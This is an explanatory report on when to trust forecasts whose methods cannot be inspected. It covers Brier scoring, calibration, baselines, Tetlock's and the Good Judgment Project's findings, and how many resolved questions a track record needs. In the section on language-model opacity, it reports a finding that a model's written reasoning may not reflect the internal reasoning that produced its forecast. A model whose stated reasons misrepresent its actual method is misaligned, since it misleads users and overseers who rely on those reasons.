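# When to trust forecasts whose methods cannot be inspected

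## What makes a forecast opaque, and how is a forecast scored?

A forecast is opaque when its user cannot examine the method behind it, because the method is secret, tacit or too complex to follow. Governments, companies and private people regularly act on such forecasts. Research on when to trust them comes from several fields. Meteorologists devised the standard ways of scoring a probability, psychologists studied human experts, and statisticians worked out what a test of a forecaster can show. Machine-learning researchers joined more recently, when language models began to forecast world events.

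A shipping manager must decide by Friday whether to send tankers through a strait that may close within the month, and she has three forecasts of the chance that it will. A retired diplomat, now a television pundit, says 30%, citing thirty years of watching the governments involved. A risk-analysis firm sells her an estimate of 85% from a model it will not describe. A language model gives her 60% and two pages of reasons. She cannot inspect the method behind any of these forecasts, though the obstacle is different for each.

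### Secret, tacit and too complex

The risk-analysis firm's forecasts are opaque because the firm keeps its data and code secret to stop competitors from copying them. Someone at the firm knows how the forecasts are made, so the firm could solve the problem by disclosing its method to the customer or, if it fears leaks, to an auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement.

Requiring disclosure doesn't help with the diplomat, who may be willing to explain his method but unable to. Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing* that "there are things that we know but cannot tell," and gave the example of a cyclist who keeps his balance without being able to say how. If the manager presses the diplomat for his method, she will get an explanation, perhaps a sincere one, that may have little to do with how he arrived at 30%. Kahneman and Klein, two psychologists from rival schools of thought about intuition,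 offer a better approach in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They concluded that judging an intuition means asking how predictable the environment is and what chance the person had to learn its regularities. A harbour pilot who reads the same tides every day and sees the result within the hour does well on both counts, but a diplomat who has lived through two or three closures of a strait probably does not.

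The language model is opaque because it is so complex. It is a neural network made up of billions of numbers fitted to a vast body of text. It takes in a question and any news articles supplied, then writes some reasoning and a probability. The program around it, called a scaffold, searches for evidence, runs the model several times and combines the results into one forecast.

Scaffolds can be elaborate. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe in *AIA Forecaster* a system they built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several copies of a model search the news independently, and each gives a probability. A supervising copy then looks for disagreements and runs further searches to settle them. Finally, a statistical correction moves the probability away from 50%, because language models tend to hedge. The AI company xAI has a simpler forecasting system, which averages eight independent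 forecasts, according to *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026). All of this is ordinary code that an outsider with access could read.

Even the people who built the network do not fully understand how it works. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside the company's models, long aimed at a full understanding of their mechanisms. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team's priorities have shifted substantially over the past year, towards safety work that can produce results sooner. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering at Google DeepMind. Lindsey also warns that more of a model's thinking now takes place internally and never appears in its written reasoning, so the manager cannot assume that the two pages of reasons show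 the model's method.

So the forecast would stay opaque even if a developer published every number in the network. The manager can learn more by asking the same question again, or by removing one article from the evidence, and seeing whether the 60% changes. Simply repeating the question is useful because Alur and colleagues found single runs unstable, with one missing a key fact and another relying on the wrong past frequency.

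The sociologist Jenna Burrell drew up a similar typology for machine-learning algorithms in 2016. It also includes secrecy and complexity, but its third kind of opacity is technical illiteracy. People who never learned to read code can't understand it, and the solution is to teach them or hire an expert. This report lists tacit judgment instead of technical illiteracy because so many forecasters are human.

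Real products mix these kinds of opacity. The *Financial Times* column *Is the world becoming more predictable?* (2026) describes Vico Technologies, whose forecasts come from AI models working within a human "harness". Even if Vico published its code, a customer would still have to deal with the complexity of the models and any tacit judgment the humans contribute.

### Trusting a forecaster, relying on a forecast

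Trusting a forecaster means expecting its probabilities to be good across many questions, including ones nobody has asked yet. Relying on a forecast is narrower, because it means basing one decision on one probability. Whether to do that depends on the stakes as much as on the forecaster.

Suppose rerouting the tankers costs $2 million, and a closure would cost $10 million if they were still on the old route. Rerouting then pays whenever the chance of closure is above 20%. All three forecasts are above 20%, so the manager can reroute without deciding whether to trust any of the forecasters. If the possible loss were only $2.5 million, the threshold would rise to 80%. Only the firm's 85% forecast would exceed it, so her decision would depend on a model she knows nothing about. She might also trust a forecaster with a fine record on elections but still not rely on its forecast about a strait.

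### From a prediction to a score

A probability forecast assigns an event a number between 0 and 100%. That number can be checked only if the question will get a definite answer, which a statement like "tensions could escalate" never will. A proper forecasting question names the event, the date and the source used to settle it. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a continually updated test of AI forecasting, gives the example of whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% over this month's value by a set date. The answer comes from a conflict database.

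A question counts as resolved once its answer is in. A forecaster's track record is the full set of past forecasts on resolved questions, with their scores. It must include the misses, because anyone can assemble a list of hits. Resolution can be faulty. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) note in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that Polymarket, a site where people bet real money on events, has repeatedly settled questions wrongly or controversially.

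The usual score is the Brier score, which is the average of (*p* − *o*)² over all questions, where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect, and a score of 1 means complete confidence in the wrong answer every time. The score comes from the US Weather Bureau, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so the original scores run from 0 to 2 and are double the modern ones.

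Brier wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to say something they did not believe. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if it has this property. In the definition that Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, use, a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability she really holds; the rule is strictly proper if no other statement does as well. For the Brier score the proof is short. If she believes *q* and says *p*, her expected score is

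*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The forecaster cannot change the *q*(1 − *q*) part of her expected score, which reflects her own uncertainty. The rest, (*p* − *q*)², is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when the probability she announces, *p*, equals the one she believes, *q*. Brier wrote that a forecaster who tries to beat the system with false certainty is "fooling nobody but himself". Someone who believes 70% but announces 100%, for example, should expect a score of 0.30 instead of 0.21, and lower scores are better.

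Other rules look just as sensible but fail. If the score is the plain distance between *p* and *o*, the same person expects a distance of 0.42 if she is honest and 0.30 if she claims certainty, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Accuracy, the share of questions on which the forecaster was on the right side of 50%, gives 51% and 99% equal credit. Paleka and colleagues would use it as a sanity check at most. Even a proper rule encourages honesty only in forecasters who want a good expected score. A prize for first place changes that incentive, and Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of one forecasting contest who admitted arranging answers to maximise the chance of winning.

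### Why calibration is not enough

People often praise forecasters for being calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen. Calibration is valuable, but it is surprisingly easy to achieve.

Two forecasters each predict the same 100 events, of which 50 happen. The first says 50% every time. Half of the events happen, so the calibration is perfect, and the Brier score is 0.25 because each forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens. The second says 90% for fifty events, of which 45 happen, and 10% for the other fifty, of which 5 happen. The calibration is also perfect, but the Brier score is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. Only the second forecaster could tell the events apart. If the risk-analysis firm assures the shipping manager that its model is well calibrated, she learns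 almost nothing about whether its forecasts distinguish a strait that will close from one that will stay open.

The constant 50% forecast lacks sharpness, the concentration of forecasts near 0 and 100%. Gneiting and Raftery say the goal of forecasting is to be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.

Judging by calibration alone can favour the worse forecaster. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, with a separate question about each one's chance of becoming pope. Giving everyone 1% is perfectly calibrated, because one in a hundred wins. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and about 0.5% to each of the rest. This forecaster is less well calibrated, because one in five of the 10% forecasts came true. The informed forecaster gets a better Brier score, about 0.0085 compared with 0.0099, but a reader could easily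 take so small a difference for noise.

Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, explains an index used by ForecastBench that is easier to interpret than a figure like 0.09. A forecaster who is always certain and correct scores 100, and one who always says 50% scores 50. The typical superforecaster, a person selected for top accuracy in forecasting tournaments, scores 68.9. A forecaster could earn that score by assigning 68.9% to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that didn't. By the same arithmetic, the 90-and-10 forecaster would score 70. This does not make the imaginary forecaster better than a superforecaster, because the questions are different.

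### Better than what?

Whether a score is good depends on how hard the questions were. Gneiting and Raftery point out that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same situations. Hence the need for a baseline, a cheap forecast such as the past frequency or the current market price, which a forecaster must beat to add anything. Skill is the margin over that baseline on the same questions. For Brier scores the usual formula is

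skill = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ baseline's score),

which gives 1 for perfection, 0 for merely matching the baseline and a negative number for doing worse. With the constant 50% as baseline, the 90-and-10 forecaster has a skill of 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 0.64.

A baseline should use only information that was available beforehand. In Brier's own example, ten rain forecasts scored 0.19 on the original scale, and it rained three times in ten. Saying 30% every time would have scored 0.42, but nobody knew that rate in advance. A forecaster using a long-run climate figure of, say, 20% would have scored 0.44, which is a fairer comparison.

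The *Financial Times* column reports Vico's claim of a Brier score below 0.15, "better than all but the best human superforecasters". But a forecaster who always states the correct past frequency, *b*, has an expected score of *b*(1 − *b*), which is just under 0.15 if 18% of the events happen and below 0.05 if 5% do. A customer could therefore match Vico's claim on a list of mostly unlikely events by repeating one number all year. Vico's score is not evidence of skill without the questions and a baseline to compare it with.

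The column also describes a successful forecast. By February 19, Vico's model gave an 89% chance of a US attack on Iran by March 31, while Polymarket gave 63.5%. The attack came on February 28, so Vico scores about 0.012 and the market about 0.133. The market price is a serious baseline, and Vico beat it. But this is a single question, presumably not picked at random, and someone with no sound method who had said 100% would have scored better than both.

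### Live tests and backtests

Forecasters can be tested live or in a backtest. In a live test, the forecaster records a probability before the event. Paleka and colleagues call this the gold standard, but it is slow, and some ForecastBench questions run for ten years. A backtest is quicker because it uses past events, and the forecaster must use only what was known before them. The instructions in *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a collection of backtests, give a language model a past date to "treat as today" and forbid it to use any memory of how the event turned out. But instructions cannot remove such memory from the model. Researchers call it leakage when information about the outcome reaches the forecaster in a backtest.

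Suppose the risk-analysis firm gives the shipping manager a record of several hundred live forecasts, including every miss, with the market price beside each one. She could calculate the firm's skill on those questions, but she still would not know whether the firm replaced its model last month, whether the 85% forecast rests on a single false news report, or whether anything in the record resembles the closing of a strait. What can she learn from a record, and what can she learn only by inspecting the method?

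## Do reputation and good arguments show who forecasts well?

The retired diplomat offers the shipping manager thirty years of experience, a familiar face from television and a fluent explanation, but no scored record of past forecasts. Most people choose their advisers on this kind of evidence. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about twenty years testing whether it shows who forecasts well.

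### Tetlock's experts

Tetlock recruited economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists whose work involved some forecasting, and let them answer anonymously. Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, report about 280 experts and 28,000 predictions. A review of Tetlock's later book, *Superforecasting*, gives 284 experts and 82,361 predictions. The two prediction totals probably count the same answers differently. Lehrer, who interviewed Tetlock for *Wired*, notes that most questions had three possible answers, each with its own probability, and a third of 82,361 is about 27,500.

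A typical question was whether inflation would rise, fall or stay the same. Others were about elections or open war in Korea, sometimes up to five years ahead. Tetlock scored the answers for calibration and for discrimination, which is how well the probabilities separated what happened from what didn't. Formal statistical models did best. The average expert did slightly worse than a simple rule that always predicted more of the same, and slightly better than random guessing.

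Much of the experts' error came from overconfidence. According to the *Superforecasting* review, about 15% of the events they gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of the events they considered certain did not.

Gardner and Tetlock report that neither qualifications nor access to classified information distinguished the better forecasters among the experts. They found that a doctorate or a professorship adds predictive value "disconcertingly close to zero" beyond what an attentive reader of a good newspaper knows. Famous experts may even forecast worse. According to the summary of Tetlock's 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, on the book-exchange site PaperBackSwap, the experts with the biggest media profiles did especially badly. That summary is weak evidence because it is second-hand and gives no number, so the manager shouldn't trust the diplomat much less for appearing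 on television.

The experts' accuracy did depend on how they thought. Borrowing from Isaiah Berlin, Tetlock called those who know one big thing hedgehogs and those who know many things foxes. The hedgehogs applied a favourite idea everywhere, liked to call things certain or impossible, and gave many arguments for one side, so they were more likely to say "moreover" than "however". The foxes drew on many sources and often changed direction in the middle of an explanation. The hedgehogs did much worse than random guessing would have, while the foxes did better than guessing and sometimes better than the simple rule, though not by much.

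The foxes also learned more from surprises. Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment*, gives Tetlock's estimate that after an unexpected outcome, foxes changed their minds by 59% of the amount their own earlier odds required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs.

Judging forecasters by their arguments can therefore mislead, since a tidy, one-sided case is often more persuasive. If producers like confident guests, that might also explain why famous forecasters did worse, although appearing on television could just as well make people bolder. Still, a foxy style is weak evidence that any one person forecasts well, because the foxes' and hedgehogs' results overlapped and even the foxes had trouble beating a very simple rule.

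### The Good Judgment Project

Tetlock's experts worked alone, which is not the best way to forecast. From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran four yearly tournaments to find better ways. Five university teams put probabilities on questions that the intelligence community chose, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before January 2012. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. Its best algorithms for combining forecasts gave the actual outcome a probability above 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts, according to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014).

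*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the 199 questions asked in the tournament's first two years. Volunteers needed a bachelor's degree and had to take two hours of tests. They could revise a forecast as often as they liked until the question closed, and their pay did not depend on accuracy.

The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to work alone, work alone but see others' forecasts, join a team, or trade in a prediction market, where participants bet on an event and the price serves as the forecast. Some volunteers also took a 45-minute course in probability, which taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average whatever estimates they could find, and beware of overconfidence.

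After the first year the researchers used scores alone to pick the top five people from each of the twelve combinations of training and group. They called these sixty people superforecasters and put them in elite teams of twelve. If the sixty had just been lucky, their results should have drifted back towards the average in the second year, but they didn't. The table gives average scores from that year on Brier's original scale, where a forecast of 50% on a yes-or-no question earns 0.50.

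| Group in year 2 | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Working alone, training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The superforecasters were about as accurate in a question's first week as people working alone were in its last, when the answer was much clearer. Forecasters chose which questions to answer, so the raw averages are a rough comparison, but the superforecasters were still well ahead after the researchers adjusted for this.

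Superforecasters kept their lead. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, report that they stayed highly accurate year after year, over hundreds of questions. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, summarise the wider research as showing that people who have been highly accurate tend to remain so.

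The experiment doesn't show how much of the superforecasters' lead came from their own ability and how much from working with each other. The researchers changed the superforecasters' circumstances as soon as they had selected them, and left no equally good forecasters in ordinary teams for comparison. This should matter to an employer who hires one superforecaster away from the team, though it may not matter to a customer who buys the whole team's forecasts.

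The effects of training and teaming were smaller. Training lowered the second-year scores of people working alone by 8 or 9% but made no consistent difference in teams. Joining a team lowered the scores of untrained forecasters by 17% in a question's first week and 38% in its last, perhaps because members needed time to share what they found.

Frequent updating was the strongest behavioural sign of accuracy, according to the 2019 overview by Mellers and colleagues. In the second year, superforecasters made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, while members of ordinary teams made 1.6. But the researchers did not randomly assign anyone to update more, so the keenest people may just update more often. The tournament also averaged scores over the days a question was open, which favours people who keep up with the news. The shipping manager, who needs one number by Friday, would benefit less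 from frequent updates.

*Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, a later reanalysis, makes the explanation for the superforecasters' scores less certain, though the scores themselves stand. It applies a type of statistical model that examiners use to separate a candidate's ability from the difficulty of the exam. With controls for several other variables, the effects of teaming and training became much smaller, disappeared or in some cases reversed. Superforecasters also stood out in "strategic responding", which is roughly how people play the tournament as opposed to how well they judge events. For instance, someone who waits before answering faces an easier question, as the falling scores in the table suggest.

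### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%?

The best-known claim about superforecasters is that they beat professional intelligence analysts by 30%, even though the analysts could read secret reports. David Ignatius published it in the *Washington Post* in November 2013, citing a participant in the project. People usually cite a later study by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and colleagues as evidence for it.

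Goldstein and colleagues compared forecasts from the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, where government analysts traded, with forecasts the Good Judgment Project made by combining its volunteers' answers in various ways. They used 139 questions from the tournament's third year that also ran on the market. The project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the market, according to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, the project's successor company. Ignatius could not have known this result, because fewer than 20% of the questions had closed when he wrote.

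The winning method pooled forecasts from ordinary forecasters and superforecasters, so this was not a contest between superforecasters and analysts. The method gave more weight to people with better records, more expertise and better test results, then pushed the combined probability towards 0 or 100%. The analysts' opinions were not weighted or adjusted in this way, and were included only as prices from a market that was apparently thinly traded.

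The research consultancy Arb (2022) notes in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* that, in the same study by Goldstein and colleagues, the outside forecasters' market did about as well as the analysts' market. A plain average of the outsiders' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts. Much of the 34.7% therefore seems to come from how the project combined its forecasts rather than who made them. Goldstein and colleagues also chose the best method after seeing the results, which makes it look better than it is, though they replied that several other methods came within 2% of it.

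The analysts may not even have been experts on the questions. A reader commenting on Arb's review pointed out that a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been betting on the price of the rouble.

Specialists have also wrongly credited the study's result to superforecasters. A 2017 paper by Mellers and colleagues described it as a victory for superforecasters by roughly 30%, and Arb also called the winners superforecasters until readers objected. Good Judgment has since confirmed that the study had no pool made up only of superforecasters. The study does support the claim that a carefully weighted crowd of outsiders, without access to secret information, was more accurate than the analysts' own market, so such access is a poor substitute for a track record.

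### How much do written reasons help?

Members of the tournament's teams discussed their forecasts in writing, and Mellers and colleagues counted the comments each member posted. Members who posted more tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.19 in the first year and 0.22 in the second. (The published figures are negative because lower Brier scores mean greater accuracy.) This is a small effect. If both measures follow roughly bell-shaped curves, then of any two team members, the one who commented more would be the better forecaster about 56 or 57 times in 100.

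A count of comments measures effort as much as reasoning, so other researchers studied what the comments and rationales said. *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* analyzed team discussions statistically and found that teams that cooperated more did better, as did teams that reasoned explicitly in probabilities. *Research summary prediction polling* describes a study of participants' rationales from a ten-year period. The accurate forecasters were good at taking other people's perspectives and keeping conflicting considerations in mind, much like Tetlock's foxes.

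These patterns could help an organisation with thousands of rationales decide which forecasters to try out, but they are much less useful to a manager judging a single memo. Forecasters who learn that "however" earns trust can also start using it more often, and a language model can be prompted to do the same.

Reading a reasoned report does not reliably improve a person's forecasts either. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) asked five analysts for their own forecasts, then had them read intelligence reports on the same questions and estimate the probabilities the reports implied. On average, reading the reports did not make the analysts more accurate. When they moved their forecasts away from what a report implied, they tended to be right.

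Stastny and Lehner also concluded that the analysts' prediction market had been more accurate than the reports. Mandel's commentary *Too soon to tell* (2019) disputes that conclusion. One problem is that the conclusion depends on how five readers interpreted the reports' prose. According to figures Arb quotes from Mandel, the readers' average Brier scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, and readers who were better forecasters themselves also inferred more accurate forecasts from the reports. Five readers is a tiny sample, but a report that can be read as making such different forecasts is a poor test of its author's forecasting skill.

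The Good Judgment Project identified superforecasters by their scores rather than their reasons, and the explanations for their accuracy came afterwards. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) describes the best forecasters as better at spotting patterns, more open-minded, better informed about politics and more willing to practise. These traits make accuracy more likely, but they don't explain how a particular person got from the evidence to a forecast of, say, 34%.

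Mellers and colleagues found that rounding superforecasters' probabilities to the nearest 10% made them significantly less accurate. The difference between 30% and 34% therefore contained real information, yet it is hard to imagine a written argument that would justify one over the other. In this respect a superforecaster is as opaque as the diplomat, but the superforecaster has a track record.

### Judging analysis by its reasoning

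Intelligence agencies have mostly judged analysts by how they work. A US directive, ICD 203, requires analysts to be objective, timely and independent of politics, and to use all available sources. They must also describe how reliable those sources are, separate facts from assumptions, consider alternatives and argue logically.

*The Limits of Prediction* (Bobby W., 2019), written by a CIA analyst for the agency's journal, argues for valuing explanation over prediction. He compares analysts to scouts who can describe the opposing team, while policymakers want to hear the final score. Analysts extrapolate well and can see pressure building in a country, but they can't know that a Tunisian street vendor's death will set off unrest across a region. They can still explain who the main actors are, what might change and which signs to watch for. An official who knows why analysts expect a government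 to survive can notice when the reason no longer holds, which she couldn't do if she were told only that its chance of survival was 85%.

Good reasoning can also get a bad score. One tournament question asked whether anyone would die in a confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the usual rate for such events, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the deadline approached. On December 11, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Mellers and colleagues report that trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

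Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, agree that accuracy is only one part of good analysis, but they criticize American agencies for never having measured it systematically. As a result, nobody knew whether the approved methods produced accurate estimates. Analysts could meet every standard in the directive and still be wrong more often than colleagues who ignored it.

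To account for luck, Friedman and Zeckhauser propose scoring many estimates together, since a poor poker player wins some hands but not a whole season. Some scholars object that every intelligence question is unique, which makes patterns across questions meaningless. Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that agencies need to know how good their analysts' judgment is precisely because the questions are new. If the same questions kept coming back, past frequencies would answer them and nobody would need an analyst's judgment.

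Analysts' forecasts can be scored even when they say "likely" instead of giving a number. American agencies already rank seven such phrases, from "remote" to "almost certain", so anyone with the archive could count how often the events under each phrase happened. To calculate a Brier score, an agency could assign each phrase a number, such as 65% for "likely". It would be better to state the number in the first place. Mellers and colleagues write that in 1961 the US joint chiefs of staff gave the Bay of Pigs invasion about a 30% chance of success but told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance", which he apparently took to mean better odds.

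The work of scoring forecasts is not much of an objection either. An intelligence official once protested that scoring nearly twenty years of estimates would mean checking at least 25,000 judgments. Friedman and Zeckhauser answer that four people could keep up by each checking one judgment a day, or five people if they worked only on weekdays.

Some judgments never get a definite answer, especially those about what a foreign leader wants. Friedman and Zeckhauser cite a study in which Mandel and Barnes were able to score 1,943 of 2,897 forecasts, or 67%. That is enough to learn a good deal about the forecasters, but the unscored third may well include the judgments that officials care about most. Readers can assess those only by their sourcing and reasoning.

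The two camps disagree less than this suggests. Bobby W. also wants agencies to hold analysts accountable for results and to count calibration towards promotion. Analysts might welcome this, because without a record of accuracy, an analyst who is usually right but misses one big event has no defence. Neither does an agency when Congress holds hearings on its latest failure. Scores would also settle some old arguments within the agencies, such as whether the long review that many estimates go through makes them more accurate or only delays them.

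## How long must a track record be before it means anything?

Suppose the risk-analysis firm shows the shipping manager its last fifty live forecasts, and its Brier score is 0.02 better than the market's. She can't yet tell whether the firm is more skilful or just luckier. The number of forecasts she needs depends on how much luck can change a score, which she can work out without knowing the firm's method.

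### Telling two forecasters apart

Suppose the market price on a question is 50%, the firm forecasts 65%, and the true probability is 65%. If the event happens, the market's Brier score is 0.25 and the firm's is 0.1225, so the firm gains 0.1275 (lower scores are better). If it doesn't happen, the firm scores 0.4225 and loses 0.1725. The event happens 65% of the time, so the firm gains 0.0225 per question on average. Even when the firm is exactly right and the market is 15 points off, this average gain is much smaller than the 0.30 difference between the two possible results on a single question.

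Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) give the general formula in *Foresight Arena*. If the two forecasts are *p* and *b* and the true probability is *q*, the difference between the scores has a variance of 4*q*(1 − *q*)(*b* − *p*)². The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is the square root of the variance. It is 0.15 when the forecasts are 15 points apart and the event is about as likely as not.

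The number of questions then follows in four steps.

1. Averaging over *n* unrelated questions shrinks the spread to 0.15/√*n*. Statisticians call this the standard error.
2. Two equally good forecasters will still show some gap by luck, but it exceeds 1.96 standard errors only 5% of the time. A test at the 5% level counts only larger gaps as real.
3. The manager also wants a good chance of noticing a real gap. To clear the bar four times in five, which is called 80% power, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors above it, or 2.8 in total.
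4. So 0.02 = 2.8 × 0.15/√*n*, which makes √*n* equal to 21 and *n* about 440.

Halving the gap quadruples the number of questions.

| True Brier gap | Resolved questions needed | Time at one question a week |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 70 | 16 months |
| 0.03 | about 200 | 4 years |
| 0.02 | about 440 | 8 years |
| 0.01 | about 1,760 | 34 years |

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov need only 348 questions to detect a gap of 0.02, because they test for a gap in one direction. They also simulated a contest that included three forecasters with a small real edge over the market. After about 350 questions, none of the three could be distinguished from a lucky copy of the market.

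The calculation assumes that both forecasters answered the same questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing AI models question by question because a hard question makes both scores worse, so its effect mostly cancels out when the scores are compared. If the forecasters answered different questions, these effects don't cancel, and the manager would need about 1,300 questions from each, assuming each forecaster's scores vary as much as those of someone who always says 70% or 30%.

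She may not need such a strict test. If she has to hire one of two firms and they cost the same, about 40 shared questions give her an 80% chance of picking the better one. She needs the 440 questions if she wants to be confident that the difference is real, for example before paying extra for the better firm.

Forecasting contests are usually much too short to show who the better forecaster is. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, imagines a forecaster who knows the true probabilities and a rival who is always 10 percentage points off, on events that are about as likely as not. The rival still has a 16% chance of winning over 100 questions and a 2% chance over 400. MacKay won his mathematics department's contest on the 64 matches of the 2010 World Cup, finishing 0.002 ahead of someone who had copied the bookmakers' odds. He concludes that he probably got lucky.

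### Questions that share a cause

Luck averages out over many forecasts only if their outcomes are independent. Suppose a firm's record includes forecasts about the closing of a strait, the price of oil, tanker insurance rates and the movements of two navies, all in the same month. If war breaks out, a forecaster who expected it will do well on all five, but the result is closer to one success than to five.

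Survey statisticians measure this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of questions that share a cause and *ρ* is the correlation between their results, from 0 for unrelated questions to 1 for copies of the same question. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the number of unrelated questions that would be equally informative. If the firm's 440 questions come from 44 crises with ten questions each, and *ρ* is 0.3, the design effect is 3.7 and the record is as informative as about 119 unrelated questions. The firm would need over 1,600 questions grouped this way to match 440 unrelated ones.

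The 0.3 is only an illustration, and real values vary widely. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on tests of language models. A model's score on 100 school mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten variants each. The effect was much weaker in a programming test, where 40 tasks from two software projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks picked at random.

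Qiu also found that when a test drew on only one to four sources, there was too little variation between them to measure the test's uncertainty, and the usual error bars were far too narrow. A firm whose record comes from a single crisis has the same problem, however many questions it answered.

Asking more questions is getting easier, but more questions only help if they are about different things. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes AI agents that produced 1,499 questions and resolved all but five, although expert forecasters who reviewed a sample of 149 rejected 12 outright.

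### Rare disasters

Suppose the manager also worries about losing a ship to a mine, which would cost $100 million. Rerouting still costs $2 million, so it is worth doing if the chance of a loss is above 2%. A forecaster puts the chance at 1%. If it is really 3%, relying on that forecast is a mistake, and she'd like to know how many similar cases she would need to see to detect the error.

The method is the same as before, except that the spread of a yes-or-no outcome depends on its probability. It is √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 0.10, if the true rate is 1%, and √(0.03 × 0.97), or about 0.17, if the true rate is 3%. The number of cases needed is

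*n* = (1.96 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.84 × √(0.03 × 0.97))² / 0.02² ≈ 287.

In 287 cases, she should see about three disasters if the forecaster's 1% is right, and eight or nine if the true rate is 3%. Seven or more would be good reason for suspicion, because a true rate of 1% produces that many less than 3% of the time. But if the true rate is 3%, she would still see fewer than seven about a quarter of the time.

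A clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. If the true disaster rate is 3%, there is still a 22% chance of no disasters in fifty cases. If there are ten comparable straits and the forecaster makes one forecast a year for each, collecting 287 cases takes almost 29 years. Mines also tend to appear in several places during the same war, so the cases aren't independent and the wait is longer.

Brier scores make forecasts of rare events even harder to judge. When the true rate is 3%, someone who says 1% scores only 0.0004 worse on average than someone who says 3%. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions that are toss-ups and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the toss-ups scores 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but does fairly well on the toss-ups scores about 0.1, which is better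 because lower scores are better. MacKay describes another scoring rule for earthquake forecasts that penalises a missed event far more heavily if the forecaster gave it a one-in-a-million chance than if she gave it one in ten. This gives forecasters a better reason to be careful with small probabilities, but there are still just as few earthquakes to test them on.

### The newsletter trick

So far the manager has been testing a forecaster she had already picked. The situation is different if a forecaster comes to her attention because of a good record.

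If 1,024 people each send out a weekly newsletter guessing at random whether the stock market will rise or fall, about 512 will be right the first week, about 256 will be right in both of the first two weeks, and on average one will be right ten weeks in a row. That sender advertises the record, and the other 1,023 keep quiet. A swindler can produce the same record alone by sending different predictions to 1,024 readers and each week dropping those who received a wrong one.

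The record is genuine, and a single guesser would have only one chance in 1,024 of achieving it, but the reader doesn't know how many others tried. A sender chosen in advance needs five correct calls in a row to pass a test at the 5% level, while the best of 1,024 senders needs fifteen.

When many forecasters are tested, some will pass by luck, which statisticians call the multiple testing problem. Prediction markets are a good place to study it because they have so many traders. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) examines 13,241 Polymarket accounts that bet on when events would happen. If none of them had any skill, about 5% would pass a test at the 5% level by luck. 7.8% passed, and an estimated 1.4% to 3.8% of all the accounts have real skill, so at least half of those that passed were probably lucky.

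Ranking traders by profit is an unreliable way to find skilled ones. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes a test that classes 3% of Polymarket accounts as skilled winners and 29% as lucky ones. The lucky accounts took 69% of the gains, so anyone who copies the most profitable traders will mostly be copying people who were lucky.

The standard correction is to require stronger evidence as the number of candidates grows, but it must also account for questions whose outcomes share a cause. Jia and Sun (2026) tested this on simulated traders in *Beyond Profit Rankings*. When their method accounted for shared events, fewer than 1% of the traders it labelled skilled were mislabelled, compared with 12.5% to 39.4% when it ignored those events.

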